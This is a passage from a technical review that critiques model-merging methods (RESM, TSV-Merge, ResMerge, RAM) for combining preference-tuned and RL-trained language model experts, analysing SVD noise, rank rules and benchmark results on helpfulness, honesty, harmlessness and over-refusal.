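To support the first claim, Yang and colleagues merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models and masked the outlier changes. They conclude that the outliers do more damage as more models are merged. However, a larger merge also combines more real changes, and over-counting alone can make some of these too large. Masking the largest entries also reduces the scale of the merged update. To separate noise from scale, we would need a control that shrinks the whole update by the same amount without masking.

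For the second claim, they counted the singular directions each layer needs to reach 95 percent of its energy and found that the number varies by layer.

### How many models it takes to hide a direction

An idealized model shows how noise could accumulate. Suppose one expert's m × m update contains a useful direction of size σ that no other expert has. Every expert's update also contains random noise with standard deviation s in each entry, independent across entries and experts. When we add n updates, the useful direction still has size σ, but the standard deviation of the noise grows to s√n. For an input of length one, the noise adds a vector of length about s√(nm) to the output.

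Random-matrix theory gives the same quantity as the limit of detection. In a large matrix, the SVD of the sum reveals the direction only if

σ > s√(nm)

With m = 4,096 and s = 0.0001, the limit is 0.0064 for one model and grows with the square root of n. A direction of size 0.02 falls below the limit when 10 or more models are merged. The loss is gradual, as the table shows for the merge sizes Yang and colleagues used.

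| Models | Limit of detection | Largest singular value of the noise alone | Angle between the true output pattern and the one the SVD finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0128 | 19° |
| 3 | 0.0111 | 0.0222 | 34° |
| 6 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 | 52° |
| 9 | 0.0192 | 0.0384 | 74° |
| 12 | 0.0222 | 0.0443 | about 90° |

Directions that several experts share are much less likely to be lost in the noise, because their size in the sum grows in proportion to the number of experts that have them. A direction shared by just two experts has size 0.04 and remains detectable with up to 39 models. Noise therefore makes the experts appear to have more in common than they do, because it hides task-specific directions first.

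A hidden direction is still in the sum at its original size, however, and plain addition passes it on to the merged model. Methods cause damage when they use the singular directions of the sum to decide what to keep, shrink or enlarge. Iso-C, for instance, would raise many directions of pure noise to the same size as everything else. TSV-Merge decomposes each expert before adding anything, so its limit of detection stays at 0.0064 however many experts there are.

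Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for DPO. One is the size of the noise, which is probably too high. Yang and colleagues trained with learning rates of at most 0.0000005, and their optimizer, Adam, changes a weight in each step by at most roughly the learning rate. A change of 0.0001 would take about 200 steps in the same direction, whereas random errors keep changing direction. Useful directions would be smaller too, so the number of models needed to hide them depends on the ratio σ/s, which nobody seems to have measured for these experts.

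The noise is also unlikely to be independent across the entries of a weight matrix. The matrix's gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token, so a group of similar labelling errors may change the weights along only a few directions. Those directions would show up clearly in the SVD, but they would be indistinguishable from task-specific ones.

### Errors that preference datasets share

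Adding models reduces independent noise because the errors differ from model to model, but some errors are likely to be the same in every dataset. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, for example, the experts for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will all learn to write longer answers.

If each expert in the idealized model has a shared bias of size 0.005, the bias is too small to detect in a single expert. With two experts, the bias has size 0.010 and the detection limit is 0.0091, so the SVD can detect it. With five experts, the bias has size 0.025, which is larger than the useful direction.

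Any test based on overlap would classify this bias as common. Iso-CTS would place it in the common subspace if it were among the largest directions of the sum. Common-Unique Subspace Decomposition would give it a dispersion of zero. Singular Value Calibration would reduce the bias from 0.025 to 0.005, correcting the repeated counting but leaving the bias at full strength. Removing it would require evidence about behaviour, such as whether the merged model still prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

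Real shared knowledge would produce the same overlap. Yang and colleagues note that modern preference datasets usually include helpfulness in their annotations, even when the main target is honesty or harmlessness. All their experts are therefore partly trained for helpfulness, and the common part probably includes both useful changes and shared bias. They regard the shared helpfulness training as itself a source of conflict, because several experts may improve helpfulness in incompatible ways.

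The evaluation might not reveal the problem either, because GPT-4 judges two of the benchmark's tests. If its judgments have the same biases as the annotators', those biases could raise the scores.

### The RESM procedure

Yang and colleagues propose Reweighting Enhanced task Singular Merging (RESM), a modification of TSV-Merge that needs no data. For each weight matrix of width d, it works as follows:

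1. Take the absolute values of the entries in each expert's layer update, and compute their mean and standard deviation for each row.
2. Add up the absolute values that exceed the row's mean by more than three standard deviations. Divide each expert's total by the combined total for all experts to get its weight αᵢ. The weights sum to one.
3. Compute the layer's sparsity Ω, which is the share of entries, over all experts, that changed by less than 0.1.
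4. Set the rank to k = d(γ₀ + γΩ), rounded down, where γ₀ and γ are constants.
5. Take the SVD of each update and orthogonalize the experts' patterns as in TSV-Merge.
6. Multiply each expert's singular values by αᵢ, keep its first k directions, rebuild the matrices, and add them all to the base.

The merged update is therefore

ΔW_RESM = Σᵢ αᵢ U⊥ᵢ Σᵢ V⊥ᵢᵀ

with each factor cut to k directions.

### Outliers as noise and as signal

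Steps 1 and 2 do the opposite of the motivating experiment, which masked the outliers on the assumption that they were noise. The weight formula counts only the outliers, and an expert with more of them gets a larger weight. The paper's appendix describes the entries above the threshold as likely carriers of task-specific knowledge, which fits the formula. But it also claims that models with larger outliers receive proportionally smaller weights, which fits the noise assumption and contradicts the formula.

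The weighting also doesn't filter out noise within an expert. RESM uses the outliers only to compute αᵢ, then takes the SVD of the complete update. Multiplying all the singular values by one number scales the useful directions and the noise equally. It leaves the singular vectors unchanged, although Yang and colleagues claim that the threshold forces these vectors to align with significant features.

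The rule can even give an expert more weight because its update is noisier. In an update made of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, about 0.9 percent (the appendix gives 0.3 percent) of the entries exceed the threshold, because the threshold uses the mean and standard deviation of the absolute values. The total of these entries is proportional to s. If expert A is pure noise with s = 0.0002, and expert B has noise with s = 0.0001 plus a useful direction of size 0.02 spread evenly over the matrix, A gets about two thirds of the weight. B's useful direction changes each entry by only 0.000005, so it has almost no effect on the outlier count.

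There is a better argument for the formula than the paper's. Adam limits how far a weight can move in one step, so a weight changes a lot only if the gradient keeps pushing it the same way. Random label errors should therefore leave many small changes, while consistent patterns in the data leave a few large ones. On this view outliers are mostly signal, so it makes sense for RESM to favour them, but masking them should hurt. Consistent patterns include systematic biases, so an expert with a large outlier total may still have learned the wrong thing.

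### A rank rule that hardly varies

Step 4 is meant to give each layer its own rank, but the 0.1 cut-off is far too high for this. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, Adam would need about 200,000 steps in the same direction to change a weight by 0.1, or more than 25 million preference pairs at 128 per batch. Preference datasets usually have tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Yu and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed weights by far less than 0.1.

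So nearly every entry counts as unchanged, and in every layer Ω is close to 1 and the rule gives about 0.8 of full rank. This is a fixed rank, which RESM was supposed to replace. A cut-off around the typical size of a change would make Ω vary between layers.

The first version of the paper, which called the method R-TSVM, used k = d(1 − γΩ). This formula gives sparse layers fewer directions, although the text says they should keep more. The published appendix has the opposite sign, which agrees with the text. When Ω is the same in every layer, the sign doesn't affect how the ranks vary.

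A rank of 0.8 also removes very little noise. In the idealized model, the largest 80 percent of a noise matrix's singular directions hold 99.3 percent of its energy. When TSV-Merge merges five experts, it keeps a fifth of the directions, which hold about 54 percent of the noise energy. So if accumulated noise were the main problem, TSV-Merge's fixed rank should help more than RESM's.

The 95 percent measure that motivated the rule is also sensitive to noise. A matrix of pure independent noise needs about 61 percent of its directions to reach 95 percent of its energy, while a matrix with one useful direction and no noise needs only that one. A layer that needs many directions may therefore be noisier than the others, and giving it a higher rank could preserve noise that the method should discard.

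The appendix supports the rank rule with a bound on how much the experts' directions overlap. It treats the directions as random unit vectors in k dimensions, whose average overlap is at most 2.5/√k. But k is the number of directions kept. Each direction in a matrix of width 4,096 has 4,096 coordinates whatever the value of k, so we can infer little from the bound about the effect of choosing k.

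### Orthogonalizing before truncating

RESM orthogonalizes before truncating, the reverse of TSV-Merge. According to the appendix, this order preserves more information about how the experts overlap. But for square matrices, such as the query and output matrices in Llama's attention layers, orthogonalizing at full rank only divides every pattern by √T and removes no overlap. The same happens in TSV-Merge without truncation.

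RESM then reduces to a weighted average of truncated updates with an additional factor of 1/T:

ΔW_RESM = (1/T) Σᵢ αᵢ (ΔWᵢ cut to k directions)

With five equally weighted experts, the published algorithm scales each update to 4 percent of its original size, so the whole merge is about a fifth as large as a plain average of the updates. Such a small change seems unlikely to produce the large improvements reported below, so the experiments probably used a different scale or order.

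The training and testing code, promised on acceptance, would settle this. Some of the models are already public, including the honesty expert for Llama 3 (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *3H Merging Llama3 Honesty*). Its difference from the base model would show how large the DPO changes are.

### The helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness benchmark

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which their developers had already instruction-tuned. The layer updates therefore contain only a second round of alignment. Yang and colleagues trained each expert with DPO for one epoch, using data annotated for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, or helpfulness with harmlessness. They tried four values of β and two learning rates, and kept the best model for each kind of data.

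The benchmark has 11 tests:

- Helpfulness is the average of eight tests covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction following.
- Honesty is the share of answers without hallucinations on 500 prompts from HaluEval-Wild, as judged by GPT-4.
- Harmlessness is the average of Salad-Bench, which measures the share of safe answers to 1,817 prompts, and OR-Bench, which measures how often a model answers 1,319 harmless prompts that look dangerous.

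The helpfulness average mainly measures knowledge and reasoning and gives almost no weight to instruction following. MT-Bench, the test for instruction following, uses ratings from 1 to 10, and the researchers average these with percentages without rescaling them. A full-point improvement on MT-Bench would raise the helpfulness average by only 0.125.

The five Mistral experts show how the goals interact. All scores in the table are percentages, except the ratings included in the helpfulness average.

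| Mistral model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Helpfulness expert | 42.48 | 60.60 | 74.84 | 80.67 |
| Honesty expert | 40.58 | 65.20 | 83.98 | 60.82 |
| Harmlessness expert | 41.90 | 59.00 | 85.43 | 69.54 |
| Helpfulness and honesty expert | 41.18 | 61.33 | 78.74 | 77.23 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness expert | 42.94 | 50.60 | 79.83 | 86.05 |

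Yang and colleagues conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. On Mistral, the honesty expert gave safer answers than the starting model, but its harmlessness average was lower because it refused many more harmless requests. They also conclude that helpfulness training improves performance on all three goals, but the helpfulness expert on Mistral lost 1.6 points of honesty.

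### Comparison with data mixing and Rewarded Soup

For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained single models on mixtures of the data. They fixed the ratio between data types by hand, selected examples by the scores of a reward model, ArmoRM, or used Hummer, a method that has GPT-4 identify conflicting preferences. Hummer gave the best results on both models.

Rewarded Soup is a simple merging method designed for preference tuning. Ramé and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to serve users who want different balances between several goals. It trains one expert for each reward and averages their weights:

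θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Tθ_T

where the λ's are at least zero and sum to one. Changing the λ's moves the model between the experts without further training. For experts with the same base, this is task arithmetic with a separate strength for each expert. It doesn't use the SVD, so it is a useful check on whether the spectral methods add anything. In the idealized model, averaging shrinks a task-specific direction and the noise by different routes, but their ratio is the same as in a plain sum.

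Yang and colleagues summarize the results by normalized gain, the average of the percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama starting model | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | |
| Llama, Hummer | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | about 10% |
| Llama, TSV-Merge | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 13.00% |
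| Llama, RESM | 59.72 | 57.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% |
| Mistral starting model | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | |
| Mistral, Hummer | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 | 1.5% |
| Mistral, Rewarded Soup | 42.16 | 60.71 | 81.43 | 72.51 | −0.2% |
| Mistral, TSV-Merge | 43.02 | 61.10 | 83.25 | 78.51 | 2.45% |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 | 3.36% |

The individual scores and the averages come from the paper's first version. The gains for Hummer and Rewarded Soup are calculated from those averages. RESM's gain on Llama, calculated from the individual scores, is 14.4 percent, slightly less than the published 14.97 percent.

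With five experts, TSV-Merge did better than every earlier merging method on both models, including those that ignore singular directions. This is evidence against the claim that preference noise prevents the split from working. If noise dominated the updates, a method that relies on each expert's largest singular directions should have lost to simple averaging, but on Mistral it beat Rewarded Soup on all four measures. Noise may still limit TSV-Merge, and five experts may be too few for the noise to accumulate.

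The ablations suggest that both parts of RESM, the new rank rule and the outlier weights, help a little. On Llama, the unweighted average of the three goals was 64.70 for TSV-Merge, 65.06 with the rank rule added, 65.10 with the outlier weights and 65.51 with both. On Mistral, the scores were 61.67, 61.98, 62.09 and 62.30. The effect of each part on honesty differed between the models. On Llama, the weights raised honesty by 0.6 points and the rank rule left it unchanged, while on Mistral the weights raised it by 0.1 and the rank rule by 0.7. This makes it difficult to link either part to the removal of a particular kind of noise.

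### Where the gain comes from

On Llama, most of the gain comes from reduced over-refusal. The starting model answered 27 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and RESM raised this to 69 percent, which accounts for 11.9 of the 14.4 percentage points of normalized gain. Honesty contributes 2.3 points and helpfulness 0.5. The safety score, measured on Salad-Bench, fell from 91.16 to 89.92 and contributes −0.3 points.

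A user would probably welcome this trade, since the model became far more willing to answer harmless questions and only slightly less safe. But calling it a large gain in harmlessness is misleading. If safety matters most, Hummer did better on Llama, raising the Salad-Bench score to 92.10 and nearly doubling the OR-Bench score. RESM reduced refusals further but lowered safety somewhat.

The normalized gain exaggerates the difference between the two models because a percentage improvement looks larger when the starting score is low. Llama started with a very low OR-Bench score, while Mistral already answered three quarters of the harmless prompts.

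The gain on Mistral was much smaller but more even. Salad-Bench rose by 6.2 points and OR-Bench by 5.6, so the merged model was safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Helpfulness rose by 1.5 points and honesty fell by 0.7. None of the original experts improved safety this much without losing a good deal of honesty or refusing more harmless requests. This is better evidence for merging than the larger gain on Llama, since a model can't improve on both harmlessness tests just by answering more or less often.

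### Merging compared with training in stages

Yang and colleagues also compared merging with training one model for several goals in sequence. The sequential model learned from data on helpfulness and honesty, then helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally helpfulness alone. For the merges, they trained three experts on the same datasets, each starting from the original model. The table gives the normalized gains.

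| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 12.21% | 0.35% |
| Plain weight averaging | 9.70% | 0.52% |
| Rewarded Soup | 10.01% | 0.27% |
| TSV-Merge | 13.47% | 0.27% |
| RESM | 14.56% | 2.83% |

Here TSV-Merge was the best earlier method only on Llama. On Mistral it tied with Rewarded Soup and scored below plain averaging. Its harmlessness average rose by 7.3 points, but its honesty fell from 62.17 to 54.95. RESM kept honesty at 59.15 with about the same harmlessness, the clearest advantage over TSV-Merge that it shows in the paper.

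This result fits the idea that TSV-Merge can damage preference-tuned models, but not that the damage accumulates. RESM's advantage fell from 2.6 percentage points with three experts to 0.9 with five on Mistral, but rose from 1.1 to 2.0 on Llama. The three-expert and five-expert settings use different experts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of models. A cleaner test would add copies trained on the same data with fresh label noise.

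The Llama figures also call for caution, because some of the scores may be copying errors. On seven of the eight helpfulness tests, RESM has the same score, to two decimal places, as a combination of TIES with Davari and Belilovsky's method, and different merges would rarely agree so closely. RESM's eight helpfulness scores average 59.68, but the paper gives the average as 60.05. Correcting the average would lower RESM's normalized gain only slightly, but its lead over TSV-Merge is also small.

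### Sampling error and independent tests

The main comparisons give one score for each method, without error bars. For a score near 57 percent on 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 points. RESM's one-point lead over TSV-Merge in honesty on Llama is a difference of five answers. Both methods answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise than it would be with separate samples. But even if their verdicts differed on only a tenth of the prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points. RESM's advantage over TSV-Merge is therefore less certain than the larger differences. The 42-point change in OR-Bench is far too large to be sampling error, and so is most of the advantage of merging over the starting models.

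Yang and colleagues varied the random seed in one comparison on Mistral, where RESM gave more stable results than DARE combined with TIES. This was expected, since only DARE makes random choices. The comparison doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if the experts were retrained with different seeds or relabelled data. That variation matters more for a claim about noise in preference training, and comparing the retrained experts would also give a direct estimate of s.

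There seems to be no independent replication of RESM. An earlier multilingual study with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, 2024), supports the broader claim that merging can balance alignment goals better than data mixing. It found that merging generally gave a better balance between safety and general performance. Combining models trained on single languages improved safety by about 7 percent and general performance by about 4 percent, but some merging algorithms did not give consistent improvements.

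*H3Fusion* (Tekin, 2026) addresses the same three goals by combining aligned experts and learning which of them should contribute to each answer. It outperformed the merging methods in its comparison by 6.18 percent and the individual experts by 11.37 percent. Unlike RESM, it needs data to train the part that selects experts. Its results therefore don't test the noise argument, but they suggest that using one fixed set of merged weights may be a limitation, however well a method separates common parameters from task-specific ones.

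## Models trained by reinforcement learning: large and small directions both matter

Noisy preference labels are one reason to doubt the usual split, but it can also fail when the training signal is clean, as it usually is in reinforcement learning for mathematics or coding. *ResMerge* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied experts trained this way and divided each layer update into a head, here only the largest singular direction, and a residual containing everything else. Either part alone could recover much of an expert's ability, more than it could for supervised experts. If so, a merging method that treats the residual as noise discards part of the update that is useful.

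### Testing the head and the residual separately

The test adds one part of an expert's update to the base model and runs a full set of benchmarks. Sun and colleagues define recovery as the resulting average score divided by the full expert's score. In experts trained by reinforcement learning, either part alone recovered much of the full score and sometimes exceeded it. In supervised experts, recovery was lower and varied more.

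This measure overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract the base model's score. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averages 34.32 on these benchmarks and the mathematics expert SimpleRL averages 38.57, so the unchanged base model would already count as 89 percent recovery. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, another mathematics expert, which averages only 28.95, it would count as 119 percent.

The paper's ablations give better evidence. For three groups of three experts, Sun and colleagues averaged only the heads or only the residuals.

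| Base model | Score of base model | Average of heads | Average of residuals | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 34.32 | 38.08 | 37.56 | 38.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.16 | 50.31 | 52.35 | 52.10 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.71 | 33.07 | 45.86 | 45.46 |

On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the heads alone gave 87 percent of task arithmetic's improvement over the base model, and the residuals alone gave 75 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so the two parts must overlap in what they do. For example, either might be enough to make the model write out its reasoning. In the other two groups, the residuals did slightly better than task arithmetic, while the heads gave only 39 and 26 percent of its improvement. The comparison is rough because task arithmetic may have used a larger scale, but if the residuals were mostly noise, it would be hard to explain how they scored 45.86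 on their own.

### Why a concentrated update still needs its residual

Sun and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning puts more of an update's energy into the leading directions than supervised fine-tuning does. The residual can still hold most of the energy, because the top direction can be much larger than any other yet hold little of the total. Suppose an update has one direction of size 5 and 400 directions of size 1. The head has an energy of 25 and the residual has 400, which is 94 percent of the total. Removing the head raises the stable rank from 17 to 400, a larger increase than Sun and colleagues measured.

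Real updates can have similar proportions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that the top direction held 4.2 percent of the energy in a supervised update of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.8 percent in a DPO update, compared with 0.6 percent in a random matrix. Both updates are far more concentrated than noise, yet most of their energy is outside the top direction.

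Other studies find that the largest directions matter more. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one direction per matrix reproduces nearly all the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning and distillation need more directions. In *Learning to Foresee* (2026), the top 10 percent of directions recovered over 95 percent of reasoning performance, and the smallest directions recovered little.

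These results conflict less than they seem. *Learning to Foresee* rescales the top directions to equalize the size of the updates but leaves the small directions at their original size. In the example above, scaling the head up to the length of the full update (the square root of its energy) would make it about four times as large. Sun and colleagues' residual contains every direction except the largest, including the second and third, so their test shows that a model can do without its top direction, but not that the smallest directions matter. With three experts, TSV-Merge keeps a third of each expert's directions, which should be enough for reasoning if the *Learning to Foresee* result holds more widely.

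*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) proposes that the largest direction activates reasoning, while the smaller ones are responsible for safety, robustness and finer adjustments. If this is right, an expert could lose its smaller directions and still do well in mathematics, so reasoning tests might not detect everything that truncation removes.

### How ResMerge combines the two parts

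ResMerge builds the merged update mainly from the residuals and adds a small correction from the heads. For each weight matrix and T experts, it works as follows:

1. Split each update into its head Hᵢ and its residual Rᵢ.
2. Divide each residual by its length to get qᵢ. Add these together and rescale the sum to length one, which gives the consensus direction q.
3. Compute c, the average inner product between q and the individual qᵢ.
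4. Multiply q by c^β and by the average length of the residuals. The result is the backbone, A. The exponent β is between 0.7 and 1, and is lower when the residuals agree more.
5. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of heads, count negative values as zero, and average them to get S.
6. Average the heads, rescale the result to length 0.2 × S × ‖A‖, and add it to the backbone.

Sun and colleagues call the first part spherical because dividing each residual by its length puts them all on a sphere. The consensus is the direction on that sphere with the highest average cosine similarity to the residuals. Every expert counts equally, and the reliability measure c affects only the backbone's length.

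The backbone is close to a plain average. Since c equals ‖q₁ + … + q_T‖/T, the backbone would be exactly the average of the residuals if they had equal length and β were 1. The method therefore differs from averaging only in that it stops experts with large residuals from dominating and shrinks the result less. For three equally long residuals at right angles, averaging keeps 58 percent of their length and ResMerge keeps 64 percent.

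ResMerge can limit the head severely. In the running example, diag(3, 2, 0) and diag(3, 0, 1) have identical heads, so S is 1. The residuals are diag(0, 2, 0) and diag(0, 0, 1), and ResMerge gives about diag(0.23, 0.80, 0.80). The first direction, which both experts share perfectly, becomes the smallest. The effect is milder in a real layer, where the head might hold 6 percent of the energy. With three experts and residuals at right angles, ResMerge would cut a fully shared head to about half its size.

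### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

The main test merged SimpleRL, Open-Reasoner-Zero and General-Reasoner (an expert in general reasoning), all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base. It covered 12 benchmarks in tool use, mathematics, reasoning and coding, and each of these four areas counted for a quarter of the overall score. The comparison included RAM, a method designed for experts trained by reinforcement learning (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*). The last two columns are calculated from the individual scores.

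| Model | Overall | Tool use | Average of the other three areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.32 | 45.6 | 30.6 |
| SimpleRL | 38.57 | 35.0 | 39.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 28.95 | 2.3 | 37.8 |
| General-Reasoner | 41.05 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 38.66 | 32.5 | 40.7 |
| TIES | 32.83 | 1.2 | 43.4 |
| TSV-Merge | 36.14 | 17.7 | 42.3 |
| Iso-C | 38.86 | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| RAM | 32.67 | 1.2 | 43.2 |
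| ResMerge | 41.08 | 37.6 | 42.2 |

ResMerge had the best overall score of any merge and matched the best single expert. But its lead over TSV-Merge, TIES and RAM comes entirely from tool use, which none of the experts specialized in. The base model was better at tool use than every expert and merge in the table, and Open-Reasoner-Zero had almost completely lost that ability. TIES and RAM seem to have inherited that loss. In the other three areas, TSV-Merge did as well as ResMerge, and TIES and RAM did slightly better.

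The result mostly shows that ResMerge protects an ability the base model already had, rather than that it preserves more of what the experts learned. It also gives little reason to think TSV-Merge discarded important reasoning skills. A user would still prefer a merge that can use tools.

ResMerge had the highest overall score among merges in three other groups of experts trained by reinforcement learning. It scored 53.74 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (next-best merge 52.49), 47.25 on Qwen3-4B-Base (next-best 45.48) and 22.34 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (next-best 20.05). The Llama result is less useful because the untuned model scored 23.90, higher than any expert or merge.

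ResMerge lost its advantage when the experts had supervised training. With supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, ResMerge scored 51.59 and TSV-Merge 52.21. With supervised fine-tuning alone, ResMerge scored 45.54, below TSV-Merge at 46.75 and task arithmetic at 47.89. These results fit Sun and colleagues' claim that the method suits updates from reinforcement learning, but they also limit its usefulness, since developers often use both kinds of training.

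### Ablations and statistical reliability

On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the residual backbone alone scored 40.21. Adding the average head at a fixed 20 percent of the backbone's length lowered the score to 39.50, while scaling the average head by the heads' agreement raised the score to 41.08. Treating more than one direction as the head gave lower scores.

Differences of this size may be noise. Sun and colleagues tried nine combinations of limits for β, and the overall score ranged from 40.40 to 41.38. If the three residuals were at right angles, the backbones from the best and worst combinations would differ in length by only about 2 percent. Such a small change in the weights should hardly affect ability, yet the scores differed by almost a point. The other two Qwen groups provide better evidence for the agreement rule, because the three versions ranked in the same order there.

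A bootstrap analysis in the appendix, which estimates uncertainty by resampling, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 3.46 points for ResMerge's lead over Iso-C. The intervals for the other two Qwen groups are also above zero. The lead remains when any one benchmark is left out.

However, the bootstrap resamples benchmarks, not questions or training runs. It shows that the lead doesn't depend on one unusual benchmark, but it doesn't show that the lead would hold on new questions. Reasoning has only one benchmark, the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, so a quarter of the overall score never varies in the resampling. Some other tests are very small. Scores on one tool-use test change in steps of 6.25 points, which implies 16 questions, so a single answer changes the overall score by 0.4 points.

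### RAM: a split by changed weights

RAM finds shared and task-specific changes without an SVD. It counts a weight as changed if an expert's training moved it by more than 0.00001. RAM averages the changes to a weight that several experts changed, and keeps a change made by only one expert at full size. Ordinary averaging of three experts would cut that change to a third, a problem Yuan and colleagues call signal dilution. In their tests, an expert's unique changes alone improved performance on that expert's own tasks with almost no harm to others, and cutting those changes to a third lost much of the benefit.

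A variant, RAM+, also enlarges the unique changes to compensate for averaging the shared ones. It multiplies them by 1 + 0.1ρ, where ρ is the expert's number of shared changes divided by its number of unique changes, capped at 2.

In the running example, RAM gives the ideal diag(3, 2, 1). But like other element-wise rules, it can weaken updates that don't interfere. The earlier updates P and Q don't interfere, but both change all four entries, so RAM treats every entry as shared and halves both updates.

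Overlap between changed weights may also be coincidence. Yuan and colleagues studied agents for coding, tool use and long-context memory, in which training changed 3.2, 46.2 and 54.3 percent of the weights, respectively. If these changes were scattered at random, 44 percent of the tool agent's changes and 52 percent of the memory agent's would be in weights that did not change in the other two agents. The actual figures were 40.8 and 47.5 percent, so chance would produce most of their overlap. Only the coding agent overlapped much more than expected, with 6.3 percent of its changes unique to it, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance.

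On these three agents, RAM averaged 64.82 and RAM+ averaged 66.55. The best competing method, DARE with task arithmetic, averaged 63.33. RAM+ also had a higher average score than each specialist in that specialist's own area. Yuan and colleagues did not compare RAM with any spectral method.

These results seem to conflict with RAM's last place on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but that low score comes from the collapse in tool use. Sun and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct group is a closer comparison because it includes the same tool and memory agents. RAM scored 52.14 in that group, about the same as task arithmetic and 1.6 points below ResMerge.

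The evaluations also differ. On four tool-use tests with the same names, the untuned model averaged 55 and the tool agent 74 in Yuan and colleagues' evaluation. In Sun and colleagues' evaluation, they averaged 76 and 79. A merge therefore had much less improvement to preserve in the second evaluation, so the methods were bound to score closer together.

*ISO* (2026) proposes merging such experts by keeping the base matrix's singular values and combining only the changes to its singular vectors. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes the base model's singular values and main directions less than supervised fine-tuning does. But a small change in the spectrum can still greatly affect behaviour. When Altaf added a random update of the same size as the real one to Qwen3-0.6B, the effective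 rank of the weights changed by only half a percent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 60 to 5 percent.

### Updates from preference training

ResMerge's main experts were trained for reasoning and mathematics, and RAM's for coding, tool use and handling long documents. No published test applies either method to experts trained to be helpful, honest or harmless. Direct measurements of the updates from preference training give some idea of what might carry over to those experts.

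RAM's premise seems to hold for these models, at least on the surface. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 81 percent of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter DPO model, and 95 percent of those in a 70-billion-parameter one, had changed by at most 0.00001. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO's updates are sparse because only some preference pairs shape them and the gradients from the preferred and rejected answers partly cancel. In experiments on GPT-2, DPO caused up to 35 times less interference between tasks than supervised fine-tuning.

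Rounding may explain part of this sparsity. Many models store weights in bf16, which keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits, so rounding erases very small changes. When Altaf trained models with weights in this format, 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed, but almost all of them changed when stored more precisely. Rounding could also create false overlap between experts. All the experts start from the same weights, and bf16 can preserve smaller changes to small weights than to large ones, so the same positions are likely to change in each expert.

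The largest directions of a DPO update may have little to do with preferences. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training as a control with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model chose the better answer in 65 percent of held-out pairs and the control in 51 percent, close to chance. Yet the two updates had almost the same size and concentration. Their top 16 output directions overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two runs with real preferences and 0.02 to 0.04 for random directions. Half of the control's labels were still correct and the preference learning was modest, so stronger training might show a clearer effect of preferences. Still, two DPO experts could share their largest directions just because they trained on similar text.

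Head-only and residual-only tests also give a different result after preference training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, trained rank-64 LoRA adapters with DPO on synthetic problems and treated the 16 largest directions as the head. On problems like those in training, the base model scored 16.1 percent, and adding one full adapter raised the score to 22.6 percent. Adding only that adapter's residual gave 15.7 percent, close to the base model's score, while adding only its head gave 0.7 percent. A second adapter showed the same pattern on these problems, although its head did better than the full adapter on less familiar ones.

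Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries the main behavioural change, but the residual also mattered on the familiar problems. Adding it to the first head raised accuracy from 0.7 to 22.6 percent, even though it did almost nothing alone. A method that tested the residual separately would therefore discard it, leaving a model much worse than the base. The problems had checkable answers and the adapters had few directions, so full fine-tuning on human preferences may behave differently.

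## Whether safety has a subspace of its own

If safety had its own subspace, a merging method could protect it while combining everything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, state two conditions that such a subspace would have to meet:

- Updates that affect safety, for better or worse, lie mostly inside it.
- Updates for unrelated tasks lie mostly outside it, and the part inside doesn't change the model's safety.

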